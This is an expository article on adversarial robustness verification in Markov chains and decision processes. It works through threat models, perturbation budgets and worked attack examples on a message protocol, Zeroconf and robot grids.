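# Adversarial perturbation of transition probabilities in Markov chains and Markov decision processes

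## Markov chains, decision processes and the requirements placed on them

Adversarial perturbation of transition probabilities is a way to model attacks on systems that behave partly at random, such as network protocols and warehouse robots. An analyst describes the system as a set of states, with a probability for every move from one state to another, and assumes an attacker can shift those probabilities by a limited amount. The analyst then looks for the shift that does the most harm. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021) developed a general framework for this in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, drawing on research on image classifiers, where a slight change to a picture can make a trained model mislabel it.

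The systems come from probabilistic model checking, an older field in which software calculates how likely a random system is to meet a stated requirement. Researchers developed the first algorithms in the 1980s, mainly to show that randomised programs were correct. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys later work, including analyses of wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers, satellites and robots, and a study of Bluetooth whose models had more than ten billion states. Most of this work assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

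### A message protocol as a Markov chain

A discrete-time Markov chain has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a table P of transition probabilities. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step. Each row gives the probabilities of all transitions out of one state, so its entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Modellers also label states, for example as "goal" or "hazard", so that requirements can refer to them.

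A small protocol for sending a message will serve as the example throughout. The sender begins in the state *start* and moves to *try*, where it transmits. With probability 0.9 the message arrives and the system moves to *delivered*. With probability 0.1 the channel loses the message and the system moves to *lost*, from which it goes back to *try*. Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, writes the protocol as a matrix with four rows:

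| From | to start | to try | to lost | to delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| try | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| lost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| delivered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the system returns to *start* for its next message. This does not affect whether or when the first message arrives, so calculations about the first delivery can treat *delivered* as the end of the run.

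In a Markov chain, only the present state affects the next one. After ten losses in a row, the eleventh attempt still fails with probability 0.1. Losses on a real radio link often come in bursts. To capture this, a modeller has to split *try* into several states, say one for a clear channel and one for a noisy channel, each with its own row.

### Requirements and satisfaction probability

A run of the chain is an infinite sequence of states in which every move has positive probability. To meet most of the requirements in this subject, a run must reach some goal. The simplest requirement, unbounded reachability, sets no deadline. In the message protocol, for example, the message only has to arrive eventually. Bounded reachability adds a deadline of k steps. Under an "until" requirement, the system must reach the goal without first entering a hazard. Oakley and colleagues give the example of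 a warehouse robot that has to bring a package to a shelf without falling down an open stairwell. If *lost* is treated as the hazard in the message protocol, the message must be delivered at the first attempt. A requirement can also include both a deadline and a hazard.

The satisfaction probability of a requirement is the probability that a run from the initial state meets it. A single infinite run often has probability zero, so this probability is defined using the finite beginnings of runs. The probability of a finite beginning is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The beginning *start, try, delivered* has probability 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and *start, try, lost, try, delivered* has probability 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.09. No run can begin in both ways, so the probabilities add. Summing over every possible number of losses gives a delivery probability of 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + …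 = 1.

The message therefore eventually arrives with probability 1. The chain does contain a run in which the channel loses every attempt, but that run has probability 0. A model checker that ignores probabilities and only checks whether a bad run exists would find this run and reject the protocol.

Oakley and colleagues measure a system's usefulness by its satisfaction probability, which the attacker tries to lower.

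### Computing the satisfaction probability

Adding up beginnings is hopeless for a chain with millions of states. For unbounded reachability the standard method is to write one equation per state. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s. Then x(s) is 1 at the goal and 0 in any state from which no path leads to the goal. In all other states it is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities:

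x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Pranger (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, an earlier version of the same lectures, writes these equations out for the protocol:

x(start) = x(try)

x(try) = 0.1 · x(lost) + 0.9

x(lost) = x(try)

Substituting the third equation into the second gives x(try) = 0.1 · x(try) + 0.9, so x(try) = 1. The other two values are also 1.

States with value 0 can leave the equations without a unique solution. Suppose the protocol had another state, *broken*, that led only back to itself. Its equation would be x(broken) = x(broken), which every number satisfies, although the true probability of delivery from there is 0. Pranger therefore takes the least solution of the equations. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, first search the graph for all states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1 and fix those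 values. The remaining equations then have a unique solution, and rounding errors cannot affect the fixed values.

For an until requirement, the only change is that hazard states also get the value 0. Setting x(lost) = 0 in the second equation gives x(try) = 0.9, so the probability of delivery without any loss is 0.9.

For a deadline, the calculation goes backwards from the goal. Let x(s, k) be the probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps. With no steps left, this is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Each further step applies the same weighted average to the values just obtained:

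x(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′, k − 1) for every state s other than the goal.

| Steps allowed | from start | from try | from lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probability of delivery within four steps from *start* is 0.99. Four steps allow two attempts, and the sender misses the deadline only if the channel loses both, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Ten steps allow five attempts and raise the probability of delivery to 0.99999.

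Pranger also shows a forward version, which makes *delivered* a state that the system never leaves, starts with all the probability on *start*, and multiplies by the matrix once per step. After four steps, 0.99 of the probability is on *delivered* and 0.01 is on *lost*. The forward calculation gives the result for one initial state, while the backward one gives it for every state at once.

As the deadline grows, the backward values increase towards the solution of the equations for eventual delivery. But if the channel loses a message with probability q, delivery within four steps has probability 1 − q², while eventual delivery has probability 1 for every q below 1. Requiring only eventual delivery therefore does not distinguish a good channel from a very bad one.

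### Writing requirements in PCTL and PCTL*

Model checkers need requirements in a formal language. For Markov chains this is usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which distinguishes statements about runs from statements about states. The formula ◇≤4 delivered, where ◇ means "eventually", is true or false of a run. The operator P turns it into a statement about a state. P≥0.95(◇≤4 delivered) holds in a state if the runs from there meet the deadline with probability at least 0.95. The last row of the table above shows that this formula holds in *start*, *try* and *lost*.

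Because the result is a statement about states, it can be part of a larger formula. For example, the lecture slides for PRISM, a standard model checker, contain the requirement that if the system sends a message, it is delivered within ten steps with probability at least 0.95.

One probability statement can also contain another. For example, P≥1(◇ P≥0.9(○ delivered)), where ○ means "in the next step", requires that the system eventually reach, with probability 1, a state from which the next step delivers the message with probability at least 0.9. The algorithm first finds the states where the inner statement holds, which in the protocol is *try* alone. It then calculates the probability of reaching *try*, which from *start* is 1. For one chain with fixed probabilities, the algorithm is efficient, since its running time grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the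 number of states, as Kwiatkowska and Parker note.

PCTL allows ◇ and "until" to apply only to statements about states. The richer logic PCTL* lifts this restriction, so a formula can combine several statements about the same run. For example, □◇ delivered, where □ means "always", is true of a run that delivers infinitely many messages. Its probability in the protocol is 1. The last row of the matrix does matter here, because without the return to *start* the sender would never start on a second message. Oakley and colleagues state their definitions for PCTL*, though most of their experiments use plain reachability and until requirements with a deadline.

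### Decision processes and policies

Unlike the sender in the protocol, an agent in a Markov decision process chooses one of the available actions in each state, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. The table of probabilities therefore has one row for each pair of a state and an action, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) treats a Markov chain as the special case with a single action in every state.

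In another set of slides for PRISM, the sender in a very similar protocol can either send or wait in state *try*. With the same choice in the present example, *send* leads to *delivered* with probability 0.9 and to *lost* with probability 0.1, while *wait* leaves the system in *try* with probability 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. A memoryless deterministic policy σ always chooses the same action σ(s) in state s, whatever happened earlier in the run. Fixing such a policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain on the same states, called the induced chain, with transition probabilities P(s, s′) = T(s, σ(s), s′). If the policy is to always send, the induced chain is the message protocol described above, which eventually delivers the message with probability 1. If the policy is to always wait, the chain never leaves *try*, and the probability of delivery is 0.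 The satisfaction probability of a decision process is therefore defined only for a given policy, or for the best or worst policy.

Policies can be more elaborate. An agent may toss a coin between actions, or let its choice depend on the past, for instance by waiting on the first visit to *try* and sending on the second. The induced chain then needs a separate state for each history. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that for many objectives the agent loses nothing by ignoring such policies, because some memoryless deterministic policy is already optimal. Deadlines are a common exception, since the best action may depend on how many steps remain. (Readers who go on to the literature should know that some authors, including Kwiatkowska and Parker, call a policy an "adversary" without having any attacker in mind.)

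Much of the theory of decision processes measures performance by cost. Action a in state s costs c(s, a), and the discounted cost of a run is the sum of γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps t, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. For a fixed policy σ, the expected discounted cost V solves the linear equations V(s) = c(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ T(s, σ(s), s′) · V(s′), which are much like those for reachability.

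### Where the probabilities come from

A system's designers choose some of its transition probabilities. For example, when two wireless devices transmit at once and their messages collide, each waits for a random time before trying again, because equal waiting times would cause another collision. The protocol's designers set the distribution of those times. The slides for PRISM list similar uses of randomness in Firewire, Bluetooth and IPv4 Zeroconf, a procedure by which a device joining a network picks its own address.

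Other probabilities describe the world and have to be measured. Examples are how often a channel drops a message, how often a sensor misreads and how fast a component wears out. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the transition probabilities are unknown at first. As Suilen and colleagues stress, any estimate of these probabilities from data carries statistical error.

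A single probability can also combine these origins. A device using Zeroconf picks one of 65,024 addresses at random. If other devices already hold m of them, it picks an address in use with probability m/65,024. The protocol's designers fixed the number 65,024, but m depends on the network the device joins.

Someone who controls a component can choose the direction in which probabilities shift, whereas nobody chooses the direction of a measurement error. In the message protocol, a person with a radio transmitter near the receiver could add noise to the channel and push the loss probability above 0.1. Oakley and colleagues describe two attackers on a protocol with random waiting times. One has taken over a sender and makes it wait longer than it should, which slows the traffic. The other has taken over a receiver and triggers acknowledgements at arbitrary moments, so that a sender moves on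 without transmitting its data. This second attack gives positive probability to a transition that was impossible in the original model. In the warehouse, an attacker can make it more likely that another robot stands in the way, so the first robot takes a longer route on average under the same policy.

These attackers differ in which probabilities they can change and by how much. Oakley and colleagues describe these limits with a perturbation set, which contains every system that a given attacker can produce by altering the nominal system (the system as its designer modelled it).

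## What an attacker may change: four threat models

For a Markov chain C, the perturbation set consists of chains with the same states, labels and initial state as C, but possibly different transition probabilities. The set always includes C, because the attacker may do nothing.

Oakley and colleagues use this set to define robustness. Take a requirement φ, such as delivery within four steps, and a number δ between 0 and 1. Let p be the satisfaction probability of φ in C, and p′ its satisfaction probability in a perturbed chain C′. Then C is adversarially robust with respect to the set, φ and δ if

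p′ ≥ p − δ for every C′ in the perturbation set.

δ is the largest drop in probability that the designer will accept. Oakley and colleagues imagine a product manager who knows how long customers will wait for a transaction and therefore wants a message to arrive within 20 time ticks with probability at least 0.9. If the protocol achieves 0.97 without an attack, δ is 0.07. The message protocol from the previous section delivers within four steps with probability 0.99. If its designer will accept 0.95, δ is 0.04, and robustness means that the formula P≥0.95(◇≤4 delivered) holds in the initial state of every chain in the set.

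Under this definition, the system fails if even one chain in the set falls below the threshold, regardless of how likely an attack is or how hard that chain would be to find. The result therefore depends heavily on which chains the designer puts in the set. An attacker may be limited physically, as when someone in a warehouse can only move certain objects, or by the wish to stay hidden. For example, an attacker who cut a sender's probability of transmitting by 90% would slow the traffic so much that an administrator would probably notice.

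### Three problems and one solution

Oakley and colleagues pose three problems about a given chain, requirement and perturbation set:

- Verification: decide whether the chain is robust for a given δ.
- Greatest loss: find the largest drop in satisfaction probability that the attacker can cause.
- Worst attack: find a chain in the set with the lowest satisfaction probability.

A matrix X represents the attack's changes to the transition matrix P, so the attacked chain has transition matrix P + X. Each row of X sums to 0 because the probabilities in each row must still sum to 1 after the attack.

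Finding the worst attack also solves the other two problems. Let p* be the satisfaction probability under the worst attack. The greatest loss is δ* = p − p*. Every other chain in the set has a satisfaction probability of at least p*, so C is robust for a given δ exactly when δ is at least δ*. In the message protocol, if the worst attack lowers the probability of delivery from 0.99 to 0.96, the greatest loss is 0.03 and the protocol is robust for δ = 0.04.

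A designer could use verification alone to narrow down δ*, and ten yes-or-no answers at different values of δ would locate it to within 0.001. But the designer would still need the worst attack to see which probabilities the attacker changed, and so which components most need protection. To settle whether a system is robust, a search must find the true worst attack, because a fairly bad one can prove only that the system is not robust.

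Oakley and colleagues call the greatest-loss problem "maximal δ synthesis". The name can mislead, because their formula, p − p*, gives the smallest δ for which the chain is robust. They ask for the largest such δ, but that is always 1, since a chain that is robust for one δ is also robust for every larger δ.

### Selected transitions and selected states

All four threat models limit the attacker by max distance, which means that no single transition probability may change by more than the budget ε. An attacker with a total budget to divide among all transitions would need a different distance. The models differ in which entries of the table the attacker may change and whether those include entries that are 0.

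In the selected-transitions model, the designer lists a set T of vulnerable transitions. A chain with transition matrix P′ belongs to the perturbation set if

|P′(s, s′) − P(s, s′)| ≤ ε for every transition in T, and

P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) for every other transition.

P′ must also remain a valid transition matrix, so a transition with probability 0.05 can fall by at most 0.05, even if ε is 0.1.

In the selected-states model, the designer instead lists a set V of vulnerable states, and every transition out of those states is vulnerable, including those with probability 0. This model fits an attacker who has taken over one component of a system and can influence everything it does next.

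Each model has a structure-preserving version, which adds the condition that if P(s, s′) = 0, then P′(s, s′) = 0. The attacker can then no longer create transitions but, despite the name, can still delete them by reducing a positive probability to 0.

Oakley and colleagues match each model to an attacker on the wireless protocol or the warehouse robot. All but the first of these attackers appeared in the previous section:

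| Threat model | What the attacker may change | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Selected transitions | listed transitions, including those with probability 0 | someone can remove barrels but not shelves, and so opens certain new paths for the robot |
| Structure-preserving selected transitions | listed transitions with positive probability | another robot blocks the way more often |
| Selected states | all transitions out of listed states | the hijacked receiver with its false acknowledgements |
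| Structure-preserving selected states | transitions with positive probability out of listed states | the hijacked sender with its long waits |

None of the four threat models lets the attacker add states, but some attackers could lead a system into a condition that its designer never thought of. To model them, Oakley and colleagues suggest giving the nominal chain spare states that no transition leads to. These states have no effect until an attack creates a transition into one of them.

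In all four models the attacker also chooses a single matrix before the run. Research on learned agents includes other kinds of attacker. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes one who draws the changed probabilities at random from a specially designed distribution, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses attackers who alter the transitions while the agent is acting.

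### Rows that nobody can attack

The attacker may be unable to change a transition even if it is on the designer's list. Each row must sum to 1, so the attacker can change a row only if at least two of its entries are free, one to lower and one to raise. If the designer lists only one transition from each state, the attacker cannot change any of them.

For the same reason, a structure-preserving attacker cannot change the row for a state with only one outgoing transition. In the message protocol, *start*, *lost* and *delivered* are such states, so even an attacker of this kind who controlled the whole protocol could change only the row for *try*.

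### Comparing attackers

Some of the perturbation sets contain others. For the same budget and list, the structure-preserving set lies inside the ordinary one because it adds one condition. The selected-states set for V is the same as the selected-transitions set for the list of all transitions out of V. So if every transition in T starts from a state in V, the selected-transitions set for T lies inside the selected-states set for V. The same is true of the structure-preserving versions of these two sets. Adding to the list or increasing ε gives a set that contains the original one.

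An attacker with a larger set can do at least as much harm, because it can still make every choice in the smaller set. A chain that is robust at ε = 0.3 is therefore robust at ε = 0.1 for the same requirement, list and δ.

For many pairs of attackers, though, neither set contains the other, and only a calculation can show which does more harm. Oakley and colleagues draw the worst attack under each of the four models on a small chain, with ε = 0.1. The chain starts in state 0, from which it moves to state 1 with probability 0.6 and to a hazard with probability 0.4. From state 1 it reaches the goal with probability 0.8, returns to state 0 with probability 0.1 and stays there with probability 0.1. A run must reach the goal within ten steps without entering the hazard. Two of the attackers control state 1. The other two control the transitions among state 0, state 1 and the hazard, but not the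 transition from state 1 to the goal. The backward calculation from the previous section gives the satisfaction probabilities in the last column.

| Attacker | from 0: to 1, to hazard | from 1: to 0, to 1, to hazard, to goal | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.8 | 0.571 |
| controls state 1, structure-preserving | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.538 |
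| controls state 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.477 |
| controls transitions, structure-preserving | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.444 |
| controls transitions | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.421 |

The structure-preserving attacker on state 1 shifts 0.1 of probability from the goal to state 0, where the system has to risk the hazard again. An attacker on state 1 who may add transitions also creates a direct transition to the hazard. The structure-preserving attacker on transitions does more damage than either, even though it adds no transitions and leaves the transition to the goal unchanged, because it can change the row for state 0 and every run passes through that state.

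### The message protocol under attack

Now let *try* be the vulnerable state in the message protocol, with delivery due within four steps. The row for *try* has two positive entries, 0.1 for *lost* and 0.9 for *delivered*. A structure-preserving attacker can only move probability between them, and the worst attack moves the full ε from *delivered* to *lost*. The channel then loses a message with probability 0.1 + ε. With two attempts, the probability of delivery in time is 1 − (0.1 + ε)², which is 0.96 at ε = 0.1 and 0.84 at ε = 0.3.

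Now suppose the chain has a spare state, *broken*, the dead end from the previous section, and the attacker may create a transition to it from *try*. At ε = 0.1 the worst attack again takes 0.1 from *delivered*, but moves it to *broken*. The row for *try* becomes 0.1 for *lost*, 0.8 for *delivered* and 0.1 for *broken*. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. The channel loses the first message and the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which brings the total to 0.88. At ε = 0.3 the same calculation gives 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.66.

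| Budget ε | Structure-preserving attacker | Attacker who may add *try* → *broken* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

For a budget of ε, the loss is 0.2ε + ε² under the structure-preserving attacker and 1.1ε under the attacker who can use *broken*. When the budget is very small, the new transition makes the attack about 5.5 times as harmful, because the sender still has its second attempt after a lost transmission but no transition leads out of *broken*. If the designer tolerates a δ of 0.04, the protocol is robust against the structure-preserving attacker up to a budget of about 0.12, but against the other attacker only up to about 0.036.

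Without the state *broken*, the attacker would gain nothing here from being allowed to add transitions. It could send the system from *try* back to *start*, or keep it waiting in *try*, but neither would delay the next attempt by more than a visit to *lost* does.

The protocol also shows that an attacker may be unable to change a transition listed as vulnerable. Suppose the designer lists *try* → *delivered* and *try* → *broken*. In the ordinary selected-transitions model, the attack just described can reduce the probability of delivery to 0.88 at ε = 0.1. In the structure-preserving version, the entry for *broken* must stay at 0. This leaves only one free entry in the row, so the attacker can do nothing.

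### Experiments on two protocols

Oakley and colleagues computed attacks on the message protocol, on Zeroconf and on robots moving through grids. They searched for each attack numerically, so the true worst case could be somewhat worse than they report.

Their version of the message protocol loses a message with probability 0.2 and has ten steps to deliver it. A structure-preserving attacker controls *try*, with a budget ε of up to 0.5. The deadline allows five attempts, so the probability of delivery is 1 − (0.2 + ε)⁵, which is 0.9997 without an attack, 0.97 at ε = 0.3 and 0.83 at ε = 0.5. The longer deadline offsets much of the attack's effect. At ε = 0.3, this protocol still delivers on time more often than the one with the four-step deadline, even though its channel is worse.

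In Zeroconf, a device picks a random address and waits to hear whether another device already holds it. Oakley and colleagues set the wait to 10 ticks and assumed that 50,000 of the 65,024 addresses were taken. The first pick then clashes with probability 0.77, and without an attack a device needs more than four picks on average to find a free address. After a clash, the device has a fixed probability at each tick of learning about it and picking again. If it hears nothing for all 10 ticks, it wrongly keeps the address. The requirement is that the device join the network with a unique address within 30 steps.

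The attacker in this experiment is structure-preserving and lowers the probability that word of a clash gets through. Oakley and colleagues compared three attackers, who control ticks 1 to 5, ticks 6 to 10 and all ten ticks respectively. Controlling all ten did the most harm, as it had to, since that attacker can copy either of the others. Controlling the early ticks did more harm than controlling the late ones.

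The early and late attacks differ in effect only because of the deadline. The probability of hearing nothing after a clash is the product of the ten probabilities of silence, and this product is the same whichever five the attacker raises. Both attackers are therefore equally likely to make the device keep a bad address after any one clash. But when the early ticks are silent, the device detects a clash later and can make fewer picks within 30 steps. If the requirement were only to get a unique address eventually, the two attacks would do the same harm.

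### Experiments on grids

In the 5 by 5 grid, a robot must reach the top right corner within 200 steps. Oakley and colleagues fixed the possible moves between neighbouring cells and drew their probabilities at random. They compared attackers who control three or five of the 25 states, with and without permission to add transitions, for budgets up to 0.3.

At ε = 0.3, an attacker who controls five states and may add transitions lowers the satisfaction probability from above 0.95 to nearly 0. A structure-preserving attacker who controls three states lowers it only to 0.85. Oakley and colleagues compare these two results, but the attackers differ in both the number of states they control and whether they may add transitions, so one cannot tell from these results alone how much of the gap is due to the added transitions. They also plot the other two combinations, five states without added transitions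 and three states with them. Both must fall between nearly 0 and 0.85, because each of these attackers is at least as capable as the weaker attacker and no more capable than the stronger one.

A smaller experiment separates the two. In a 3 by 3 grid, the robot starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the top right corner within six steps while avoiding two hazards. Oakley and colleagues let the attacker control one state at a time and calculated the loss for each, with and without permission to add transitions, at the same budget. The table gives the results for four of the nine states.

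| Controlled state | Structure-preserving, ε = 0.1 | May add transitions, ε = 0.1 | Structure-preserving, ε = 0.2 | May add transitions, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.0066 | 0.17 | 0.0066 | 0.26 |
| cell above the start, next to a hazard | 0.094 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| centre | 0.056 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| cell below the goal | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

For the same state and budget, letting the attacker add transitions increases the loss in every row, but by very different amounts. At ε = 0.1, the loss grows by a factor of about 1.6 next to the hazard, about 4 in the centre and about 26 at the start. The nominal chain already has a transition into a hazard from the cell above the start, so a structure-preserving attacker can do serious harm there by making that transition more likely.

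The zeros for the cell below the goal follow from the rule about rows. The robot moves from there to the goal with probability 1, so a structure-preserving attacker has no second positive entry to shift probability to. At the start, doubling the budget doesn't help this attacker, because the row's only positive entries are 0.1 and 0.9 and the worst attack already moves the whole 0.1 to the other entry.

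The large losses at the start call for caution because the selected-states model puts no limit on where an added transition may lead. The attacker can make the robot jump from a controlled cell to any other cell in one step. The start does not border either hazard, and new moves to neighbouring cells could not cause a loss of 0.17 there at ε = 0.1, so the attack must send the robot straight into hazards two cells away. Such a jump may be realistic in a network protocol, where an attacker can sometimes make the software skip several stages. It is not realistic in a warehouse, so the selected-states results for the grids probably overstate what an intruder could do to a robot.

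Oakley and colleagues also tested attackers with more plausible powers on the 5 by 5 grid. These attackers control the transitions between neighbouring cells in a block of six or nine cells at the bottom right, and any transitions they add must be diagonal moves within the block. Here too, the attackers who could add transitions did more harm than the structure-preserving ones.

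## How the size of a change is measured

Every attack in the previous section had a budget in max distance, so no single probability could change by more than ε. In a row with two successors (possible next states), this also limits the total probability the attacker can move to ε. In longer rows, the total can be much larger. Suppose a state has 100 equally likely successors, each with probability 0.01. With a max distance of 0.01, the attacker can double the probability of 50 successors and reduce the other 50 to zero, which moves half of all the probability in the row. If the budget instead limits the sum of the absolute changes in the row to 0.01, the attacker can move only 0.005, a hundredth as much.

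### The distances

Let p be the nominal row, p′ the attacked row and x(i) = p′(i) − p(i) the change in the probability of successor i. Five measures of the change in a row are in common use:

- Max distance: the largest |x(i)|.
- L1 distance: the sum of all |x(i)|.
- Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of all x(i)².
- Relative change: the largest |x(i)| / p(i).
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p′(i) · ln(p′(i) / p(i)), in units called nats.

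The attacker can add probability to one successor only by taking it from another, so the L1 distance counts the moved probability twice. The total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, is the amount of probability moved.

*Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, by Chen, Feng and colleagues, compares three ways to measure a change to a whole matrix: the largest change in any entry, the largest L1 distance in any row, and the sum of the absolute changes in all entries.

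Total variation is the most useful of these measures for predicting harm. If an attack moves at most t of the probability in each row, then at each step the attacked system behaves like the nominal one with probability at least 1 − t. Over k visits to vulnerable states, the loss in satisfaction probability is therefore at most 1 − (1 − t)ᵏ. With two attempts in the message protocol, an attacker who moves 0.1 in each row can cause a loss of at most 0.19. The worst attack in the previous section, which used the dead end *broken*, caused a loss of 0.11.

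A similar bound holds for discounted rewards. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study an attacker who replaces an agent's actions before they reach the system. They show that if the replacement moves at most t of the probability in any row and rewards are at most R, the agent loses at most 2γRt/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This bound is loose. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it equals 180t, but the total discounted reward never exceeds 10, so the bound is informative only for t below about 0.056.

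### What each budget allows

The rows within a given distance of the nominal row form a ball around it. With three successor states, one can draw this ball in a triangle. Each corner represents the row that leads to one state with certainty, and each edge represents the rows that give one state zero probability.

A max-distance budget gives a regular hexagon and a Euclidean budget gives a disc. An L1 budget also gives a hexagon, which is the same for an L1 radius of 2ε as for a max distance of ε. With four successors, these two budgets differ, because a max distance of ε lets an attacker add ε to two entries and take ε from the other two, for a total L1 change of 4ε. The triangle's edges cut off any part of these shapes that extends past them.

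The size of these three balls does not depend on the nominal row, except where the edges of the probability simplex cut them off. A relative budget of 10% lets an entry of 0.5 change by 0.05, but an entry of 0.01 by only 0.001. Entries of zero stay at zero, so the attacker cannot create transitions, and with a budget below 100% the attacker cannot delete them either. The KL ball is rounded and narrow in the directions that change the probabilities of rare successors. Deleting a transition with probability q takes a KL budget of at least −ln(1 − q), which is 0.105 nats for q = 0.1. Creating a transition makes the divergence infinite, so no finite KL budget allows it.

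The choice of distance affected one of the comparisons in the previous section. On the small chain with a hazard, both attackers who controlled state 1 had a max distance of 0.1, but the structure-preserving attacker lowered the satisfaction probability only to 0.538, while the one who could add transitions lowered it to 0.477. The second attacker moved 0.2 of probability and the first moved 0.1, because the new transition gave the second another entry to raise. Under an L1 budget of 0.2, each could move only 0.1, and the second attacker would move it all from the goal to the hazard and reach 0.500. So more than a third of the gap between the two attackers came from how the budget was measured.

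### Converting one distance into another

The table gives the best general conversions between L1 and each norm, and standard bounds for the other two measures. The attacker can change n entries of the transition row, and m is the smallest nominal probability among them.

| Measure | Largest L1 distance if the measure is at most r | Largest value of the measure if the L1 distance is at most r |
|---|---|---|
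| Max distance | nr if n is even, (n − 1)r if n is odd | r/2 |
| Euclidean distance | √n · r | r/√2 |
| Relative change | r | r/(2m) |
| KL divergence | √(2r) | r²/(2m) |

The last entry in the middle column is Pinsker's inequality. The bounds that contain m become useless as m approaches zero, because a tiny absolute change to a rare transition can be a large relative change.

A robustness result can lose most of its strength when it is converted from one distance to another. In the row with 100 successors, an L1 ball needs a radius of 1 to contain every attack with a max distance of up to 0.01. That ball also contains an attack that moves half the probability to a single successor, which has a max distance of 0.5. A proof of robustness only against attacks with a max distance of up to 0.01 would not cover that attack.

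### One budget per row or one for the whole system

In this example, a message has to pass through ten relays, each of which forwards it with probability 0.99 and otherwise drops it. Without an attack, the message gets through with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. The table compares three attackers who can lower the forwarding probabilities.

| Budget | Worst attack | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|
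| L1 distance of 0.02 in every row | every relay falls to 0.98 | 0.817 |
| L1 distance of 0.02 over the whole matrix | one relay falls to 0.98 | 0.895 |
| Euclidean distance of 0.0141 over the whole matrix | every relay falls to 0.987 | 0.876 |

The first attacker is present at every relay, for instance through a flaw in software that they all run. The second has limited effort, perhaps one jamming transmitter, and must decide where to use it. With a total budget of 0.2, the second attacker could make the same changes as the first, but it would do slightly more harm by using the whole budget on one relay, which lowers the probability of delivery to 0.813. The Euclidean budget is just large enough to lower one relay's success probability to 0.98. Because squaring shrinks small changes more than large ones, an attacker with this budget does best by spreading its effort evenly. Oakley and colleagues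 suggest a total Euclidean budget for attackers with cumulative limits but leave the analysis to later work.

When each row has its own budget, the attacker's changes to one row don't affect which changes it can make to another. Researchers call such perturbation sets rectangular. A total budget removes this independence and makes the worst attack harder to compute, as Chen and colleagues show. Budgets can also differ between rows. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) gives each state-action pair its own radius, so a designer can assign a small budget to a well-guarded component and a large one to an exposed component.

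All of these budgets count a change to a row once, however often the system visits that state. This suits an attacker that reprograms a device, but not one that uses energy on every transmission it jams. A budget can also limit an average. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the attacker uses resources to replace the transition table from which an agent learns, and only the expected amount must stay within the budget. The attacker can therefore choose a replacement that exceeds the budget if it does so rarely enough.

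### Physical limits and statistical error

A designer can sometimes derive ε from what an attacker can physically do. In Zeroconf, an attacker who occupies 1,000 more of the 65,024 addresses raises the probability of a clash by about 0.015. An attacker who takes over a component for a fraction r of the time can replace the nominal row with any other row during that time. The resulting mixture moves at most r of the probability, so its L1 distance from the nominal row is at most 2r. For example, jamming a tenth of all transmissions in the message protocol lowers the probability of delivery per attempt from 0.9 to 0.81.

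In other work, ε stands for estimation error. Suilen and colleagues describe two ways to build a perturbation set from data. One uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin around each transition probability, and the other uses the Weissman bound to put an L1 margin around each row. After N observed transitions from a state, Hoeffding's inequality puts any one true probability within √(ln(2/α) / 2N) of its observed frequency, with confidence 1 − α. With the same confidence, the Weissman bound puts the whole row within an L1 distance of √(2 ln((2ⁿ − 2)/α) / N) of the observed frequencies.

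Suppose the state with 100 successors yields 1,000 observations, ten for each successor. To cover all 100 probabilities at once with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.064 on each. For the same data and confidence, the Weissman bound gives an L1 radius of 0.38. An adversary who may choose any row within the Hoeffding margins can concentrate all the probability on 14 successors, which moves 0.86 of the probability, compared with at most 0.19 within the L1 radius. Sharper inequalities for rare events would narrow the Hoeffding margins.

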